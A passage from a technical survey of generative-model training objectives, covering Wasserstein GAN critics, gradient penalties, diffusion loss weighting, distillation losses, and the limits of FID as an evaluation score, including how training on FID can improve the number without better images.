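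The theorem compares k points with the whole training set, whereas training compares two random batches. Stanczuk and colleagues leave the extension to random batches open, but their measurements on faces suggest that something similar happens. They also estimate how many samples would avoid the problem. For a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, reducing the sampling error in W1 to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples. Earlier research had estimated about the same dimension for CIFAR-10 and face images.

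They tried two remedies. The first was entropic smoothing with the usual correction, which greatly reduces the sampling error. With strong smoothing, two samples of 500 from the same Gaussian were already close together. The second was to drop the critic and compute the smoothed distance directly on each batch, which another group had done successfully on eight Gaussians in the plane. On faces, both methods still produced blurry images across a wide range of smoothing strengths.

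Stanczuk and colleagues therefore blame the pixel distance itself. They give examples in which a slightly altered picture is further from the original than a completely unrelated picture is. This affects which mistakes a limited generator will make, but it can't fully explain the blur, because the exact W1 is zero only when Q equals P, whatever distance between images it uses. With little smoothing, the blur may come from the sampling error of W1, which remains. With a lot of smoothing, it may arise because the loss approaches the energy distance, which controls W1 only weakly in high dimensions.

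The experiments support the first half of the paper's title better than the second. In practice, Wasserstein GANs do not approximate W1 closely, and approximating it closely on small batches makes images worse. But training on the exact W1 between P and Q was not possible for images in these experiments, so they do not show what minimising that distance would do.

### Gradient penalties and tuning

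If Wasserstein GANs don't measure W1 accurately, their success needs another explanation. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, suspected that the gradient penalty was responsible, and applied it to non-saturating GANs, which use the variant of the original loss in which the generator minimises −log D.

Fedus and colleagues first tested a version of the parallel segments example from Arjovsky and colleagues. The data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator could produce points on any line. JS gives no useful gradient when the two lines are parallel, but the non-saturating GAN still moved its line onto the data. Fedus and colleagues measured success by the squared Fréchet distance between the fitted Gaussian and the true one. For Gaussians this is exactly the square of W2, so the measurement does not depend on a critic.

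The result is compatible with Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem that a perfect discriminator gives the generator no gradient, because the gradient depends on the loss and on how flat the discriminator really is. A discriminator usually computes an unrestricted score and then squashes it to a value D between 0 and 1. The generator's gradient is proportional to D times the slope of the score for the loss log(1 − D), and to 1 − D times the same slope for −log D. If D is 0.001 at a generated point, the second gradient is 999 times as large as the first. This second gradient vanishes only if the score is flat too, and in a real network it usually isn't.

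The non-saturating GAN fitted the line less well in higher dimensions, and it got worse when the discriminator had 100 updates for every generator update instead of 10 or fewer. Gradient penalties helped in both cases, although the theory behind them was unrelated to this loss.

The penalties also made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to its settings on coloured digits, CIFAR-10 and faces. Across 27 combinations of settings for each model, it performed about as well as a Wasserstein GAN with the same penalty, and it used one discriminator update per generator update instead of the Wasserstein GAN's five. The Wasserstein GAN still scored best on coloured digits and CIFAR-10 when measured by an independent Wasserstein critic, whereas Im and colleagues found no advantage on that criterion from training on the Wasserstein loss. On faces, the Wasserstein GAN failed completely with some settings.

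Stanczuk and colleagues later trained both kinds of GAN on eight Gaussians, using discriminators designed never to exceed a slope of 1, and both improved. Limiting the discriminator's slope also changes the distance, so the improvement can't be credited to regularisation alone. With a Lipschitz discriminator, the original loss no longer measures JS, and Kunkel and Trabs proved that it then controls W1. The experiments therefore suggest that the discriminator's slope matters more than the formula that turns its outputs into a loss.

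Tuning is the other possible explanation. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GANs on four datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* and also tested a variational autoencoder. They used nearly the same architecture for every GAN and tried 100 random combinations of settings for each model and dataset. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starts. The table gives the average FID (lower is better) for six of the GANs and the autoencoder.

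| Model | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, generator minimises log(1 − D) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original GAN, generator minimises −log D | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares GAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein GAN, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
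| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most GANs can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that no GAN was best on every dataset. They could not reliably tell the models apart when the tuning budget was small. A poor model with a large budget could also beat a good one with a small budget, so a paper's best score may mainly reflect the number of settings tried.

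The differences in the table are still too large to ignore. On faces, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 3.3. On digits, the non-saturating GAN did better. The Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although on digits the difference was well within the noise. The study gives good evidence that tuning matters and that no single loss is best on every dataset, but weaker evidence that the loss makes no difference.

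The study's conclusion is also broader than its experiments. Lucic and colleagues note that larger networks or harder data might reveal larger differences between the losses. None of the models was trained on FID, the study's main score, and a model can score well on it by copying its training data.

Later tools make it easier to vary one component at a time. *StudioGAN* (2022) is a software library and benchmark that lets researchers combine 4 adversarial losses and 12 regularisation methods. In its evaluation, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more diverse but lower-quality images than BigGAN. The two models differ in their whole architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a distance.

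The cluster experiments of Li, Zhang and Farnia and the divergence term that Huang and colleagues added to flow matching give more direct evidence about the effect of the objective. Huang and colleagues knew the true density of their Gaussian mixture, so they could measure total variation on it without a critic.

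## What models in use are trained and judged on

The experiments above mostly used small GANs and normalising flows. Most text, image and video generators in use today learn a prediction task instead. Giapitzakis and colleagues point out that language models and diffusion models both generate in many small steps and learn each step by supervised learning, with correct answers from the data.

### Likelihood for text and weighted denoising for images

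Language models are first trained by maximum likelihood on tokens (words or pieces of words), so training aims to minimize KL(P‖Q) over whole sequences. This loss takes little compute because the vocabulary is finite, so the network can output a probability for every possible next token, and because one pass over a text yields the predictions for every position.

KL adds up over the tokens of a text. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the lowest possible value, KL reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, and from there on Pinsker's inequality gives no information about TV. After training a chatbot's model on text, developers usually train it further on human ratings and other rewards, which deliberately moves Q away from the distribution of the original text.

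Image and video models mostly train on denoising or flow matching. Let γ be the logarithm of the noise variance divided by the squared strength of the signal, so that γ rises with the noise. If z is the true noise and ẑ the network's prediction, the training loss has the form

½ ∫ w(γ) · E|ẑ − z|² dγ,

where the developer chooses the weights w(γ). If w is 1 everywhere, this is an upper bound on the average of −log q(x), apart from two terms for the ends of the noise range, so the nominal target is again KL(P‖Q). Each update needs only one random noise level and one network evaluation per example. Flow matching predicts a velocity instead of the noise, which amounts to a different choice of weights.

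Developers rarely set w to 1. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DDPM, an influential early diffusion model, whose loss gives low noise levels less weight so that training focuses on the harder task of denoising very noisy images. Diederik Kingma and Ruiqi Gao showed that if w never falls as the noise grows, such a loss is an average of bounds on the KL divergence between noisy versions of P and Q, at many noise levels. Noise hides fine detail, so this target is less sensitive than KL(P‖Q) to errors in individual pixels. In practice the weights often fall again at the highest noise levels, so this interpretation is only approximate.

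### Losses for fast generators

Diffusion sampling is slow because it runs a large network at every step. Many developers therefore distil a trained diffusion model, the teacher, into a generator that needs only a few steps. *SenseFlow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distils two large text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters) and FLUX.1-dev (12 billion), into four-step generators.

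Their main loss is the reverse divergence KL(Q_t‖R_t), averaged over noise levels t, where Q is the generator's distribution and R is the teacher's. The reverse direction is practical because it averages over the generator's own outputs and its gradient doesn't require densities. Training adds noise to a generated image and computes the difference between the scores of Q_t and R_t. The teacher supplies the score of R_t. A third network, also a diffusion model, learns the score of Q_t and is continually updated on the generator's latest outputs.

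The third network has to keep up with the generator, which changes at every update. When it fell behind on the 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable. Ge and colleagues fixed this by moving the third network's weights slightly towards the generator's after each generator update.

The reverse divergence hardly penalises missing modes, as with the early GANs. The student's target is also the teacher's distribution R, not the data distribution P, so a perfect student would reproduce all the teacher's errors.

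Ge and colleagues add an adversarial loss that does use real images. Its discriminator D can output any number, and training lowers

E_P[max(0, 1 − D(x))] + E_Q[max(0, 1 + D(x))].

If D could be any function, the best choice would be 1 wherever p exceeds q and −1 elsewhere, and the minimum loss would be 2 − 2 · TV(P, Q), so this loss nominally targets total variation. The real discriminator consists of small trainable networks on top of large frozen vision networks, so the generator reduces something much closer to a neural distance.

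Optimal transport can now also be used to train large one-step generators. In *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) use the entropically smoothed transport cost with the usual correction. For each generated point, one transport plan gives a weighted average of real points, and a second gives a weighted average of generated points. The difference between the two averages gives the direction to move the point, and it is zero everywhere only when Q equals P. The generator is then trained with a squared-error loss to output the moved points. They chose this target because the KL version requires the unknown score of Q, and the gradient of a kernel distance can vanish when Q is far from P.

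On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their generator reached an FID of 1.29 with a single network evaluation per image. Sampling was about 100 times faster than with multi-step diffusion models of similar FID. This is progress over earlier attempts to train on a smoothed transport cost, which produced blurry faces, but an FID of 1.29 doesn't show that the transport distance is small.

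### What FID measures

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the standard score for image generators. To compute it, an evaluator runs real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records 2,048 numbers for each image from one of its last layers. If these features have means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q, then

FID = |μ_P − μ_Q|² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2)).

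This is the squared W2 distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances. It can't exceed the squared W2 distance between the actual feature distributions, because no pair of distributions with the same means and covariances is closer than the Gaussians. So if the feature distributions converge in W2, FID goes to zero, but FID can go to zero without them converging. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It is therefore zero between the standard Gaussian and the earlier two-point distribution, which have the same mean and variance.

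The same thing happens with 2,048 features. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a distribution on at most 4,096 feature vectors that has exactly the mean and covariance of the real data, and therefore an exact FID of zero. The distribution puts two points on each principal axis of the covariance, one on either side of the mean, and weights them in proportion to the variance along that axis.

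In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) did something similar with actual images, adjusting the pixels of 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set.

Real photographs can score 58.6 because of small-sample bias. A sample of fewer than about 2,000 images can't determine a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features. On CIFAR-10, Chen found an FID of 24.3 between two sets of 2,000 real images and 1.99 between two sets of 25,000. The bias shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n, which suggests it is about 1 for the customary 50,000 images. That is a large part of the scores near 2 that good CIFAR-10 models get. More data cannot remove the other flaw, since a two-humped distribution with matching moments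 scored 2.00 at 25,000 images, almost the same as the 1.99 for real data.

Berthet and colleagues propose replacing FID with a sliced Wasserstein distance on the same features. This distance is zero only when the feature distributions are equal. In their tests, it distinguished a diffusion model's output from real images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. It still cannot detect differences that the classifier's features leave out, and it controls the full Wasserstein distance only weakly in 2,048 dimensions.

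FID can also get worse when individual images improve. Many image models use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt or class label on each denoising step. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes cases in which more guidance, or more sampling steps, raised the average quality score of single images but worsened FID. Strong guidance also reduces diversity, which a distance between distributions should penalise, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a flaw in FID.

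### Training directly on FID

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, tested FID as a training loss. FID needs tens of thousands of images, but a training batch has about a thousand, so they kept running averages of the feature means and covariances over many batches and computed the gradient only for the current batch. Without the running averages, training made FID worse, from 3.31 to 3.84.

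The table shows results for one small ImageNet generator after further training on features from one or more networks. SigLIP and MAE are newer vision networks than Inception. The last two columns divide each Fréchet distance by its value for real validation images, so 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the validation images are. None of the versions of the generator was trained on CLIP features.

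| Further training on | FID | Ratio with CLIP features | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training a small generator on Inception features brought its FID to less than half the value for real images, and larger generators reached 0.72. Measured with CLIP features, however, the small generator's images were still 21 times as far from the training set as real images were. The model trained on SigLIP features had more than twice the original FID, but its objects looked better formed. In a preference study, people liked the further-trained models better than the originals but still preferred real photographs to the best of them.

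Further training on FID can also do harm. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "Fréchet hacking". They froze a generator and learned a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The pattern improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56 even though it was clearly visible. In a separate training run on Inception features, the Inception score improved by 29.4 percent between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the score based on CLIP worsened by 8.5 percent.

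To fix this, they add a feature network that they keep training to maximize the Fréchet distance. They rescale its features so that it cannot increase the distance just by making all its outputs bigger. This brings back the discriminator of a GAN, but compares means and covariances instead of using a single output. Adding the network reduced the average distance ratios of two larger generators by 32 to 41 percent compared with fixed features alone.

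### Why likelihood and FID disagree

Early comparisons between likelihood and GAN training found a large gap between log density and sample quality. A similar gap exists between diffusion models, even though they all train on some form of denoising. Esfandiari and colleagues compared EDM, an NVIDIA model designed for image quality, with VDM, which trains on the likelihood bound. They also combined the two without further training, using EDM at high noise levels and VDM at low ones. Lower is better in every column.

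| Model | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, bits | ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Combined | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

The combined model was at least as good as both of its parts on every measure, so likelihood and FID don't have to conflict. Varying the noise level at which the model switches between its parts shows why they usually do. On CIFAR-10, moving the switch up from the lowest noise levels to the best position improved the likelihood from 3.09 to 2.63 bits, while FID stayed between 2.01 and 2.05. Moving it further barely changed the likelihood but raised FID to 7.73.

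At the best position, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of four or five brightness levels out of 256, which is barely visible. Even lower noise levels make up more than a third of VDM's range of γ, and they get the same share of the likelihood bound's weight because the bound weights all values of γ equally. FID depends mainly on larger structures, which the model determines at higher noise levels.

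A difference of 0.58 bits per pixel value adds up to a KL difference of about 1,800 bits across 3,072 values, while FID practically doesn't change. Two models with nearly the same FID can therefore have very different values of KL(P‖Q).

The weights also mattered in other work. *Loss Functions in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, for networks that predict noise or velocity, a weighted loss gave better FID on CIFAR-10 than the likelihood bound. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) compares each model's loss with an estimate of the lowest possible loss at each noise level. Models that fit poorly at high noise also had poor FID. But in one intermediate region, the models with the worse fit had better FID, apparently because they fit somewhat lower noise levels more closely.

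A lower loss at fixed weights doesn't reliably improve FID. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), averaging the predictions of several diffusion models improved the score-matching loss but did little for FID. Small random changes to the score, about as large as the improvements from averaging, made FID vary erratically.

### Good images in the wrong proportions

The theory of score error suggests that the relative weights of separate clusters are harder to get right than the appearance of each cluster. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured this on EDM, trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, but EDM produced too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer.

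With EDM's standard sampler, the class frequencies were off by 9.5 percent on average, compared with 2.4 percent expected from chance alone. A sampler that adds noise and takes 256 steps gave errors of 12 to 17 percent. Khilar concludes that this sampler roughly doubles the imbalance. These figures support a slightly smaller increase, but they do show that part of the error comes from the sampler rather than the trained network.

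Khilar also tested when an image's class becomes fixed by pausing the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarting it 12 times from each pause, and counting the resulting classes. The choice between vehicle and animal was settled at about twice the noise level of the choice between animals. The imbalance became detectable around when the choice between vehicle and animal was settled, well before fine detail appears.

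Khilar tested whether the proportions were the only problem by reweighting the real images until their class proportions matched the model's. One statistic describes how unevenly each pair of classes separates as the noise falls. Reweighting raised its correlation between model and data from 0.11 to 0.974, compared with 0.981 between two halves of the real data. The test uses a classifier, so it would miss errors of texture or style within a class.

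Steering the sampler towards the right proportions reduced the average error from 11.9 to 7.4 percent, while FID hardly changed, from 12.93 to 12.98. (Both FID scores are high partly because each run had only 2,500 images.) FID hardly changed because it squares the shift in the mean feature vector. Moving one percent of the images from one class to another shifts this vector by one percent of the distance between the two class means, and squaring the shift leaves only 0.0001 of the squared distance.

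Diffusion models can get proportions right, though. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) trained one on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, mixed in a ratio of 40 to 60. Its samples matched the true share to within a relative error of 1 percent. When two clusters are far apart, changing their weights hardly alters the score of the clean data, but at intermediate noise levels the clusters overlap and the score does depend on the weights.

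Dennehy and colleagues then changed the noise schedule so the sampler spent much less time at those levels. The error rose to 31 percent, or about 12 percentage points, while the digits looked as good as before. Fast samplers that skip noise levels may therefore distort proportions without any visible sign.

Text-to-image models add another complication, because their output depends on the prompt. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the gender ratios for different occupations in Stable Diffusion's images with those in its training data. Training captions often state a person's gender and the test prompts did not, which helps explain why the model at first seemed to exaggerate the data's bias considerably.

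Suppose half of the engineers in the training images are women, but most of their captions say "female engineer". The images captioned simply "engineer" then mostly show men, and a model that reproduces their distribution exactly will mostly draw men for the prompt "engineer". When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences between captions and prompts, the exaggeration shrank drastically. Giapitzakis and colleagues take this to mean that the differences explain much of the exaggeration but not all. They can't explain the imbalance that Khilar found, because the model in that study takes no prompts.

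### What measurements on real data can establish

Class counts give a lower bound on total variation, which is an exact distance. If the counts for ten equally common classes are off by 9.5 percent on average, nearly 5 percent of EDM's output would have to change class to match P. Its total variation from P is therefore at least about 0.04, after allowing for chance and mistakes by the classifier. Any other event whose true probability is known, or can be estimated from held-out data, gives a lower bound in the same way.

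An upper bound would have to cover every event, which is impossible with a finite set of real images unless we make assumptions about P. The theorems that give upper bounds for diffusion models depend on the error against the true score, which is unknown for real images. Even for handwritten digits, Dennehy and colleagues had to use trained models in place of the true score. The entropy of P is also unknown, so the combined model's 2.63 bits could be close to the best possible value or far above it. Researchers can therefore compute exact distances only for artificial data whose distribution they know.
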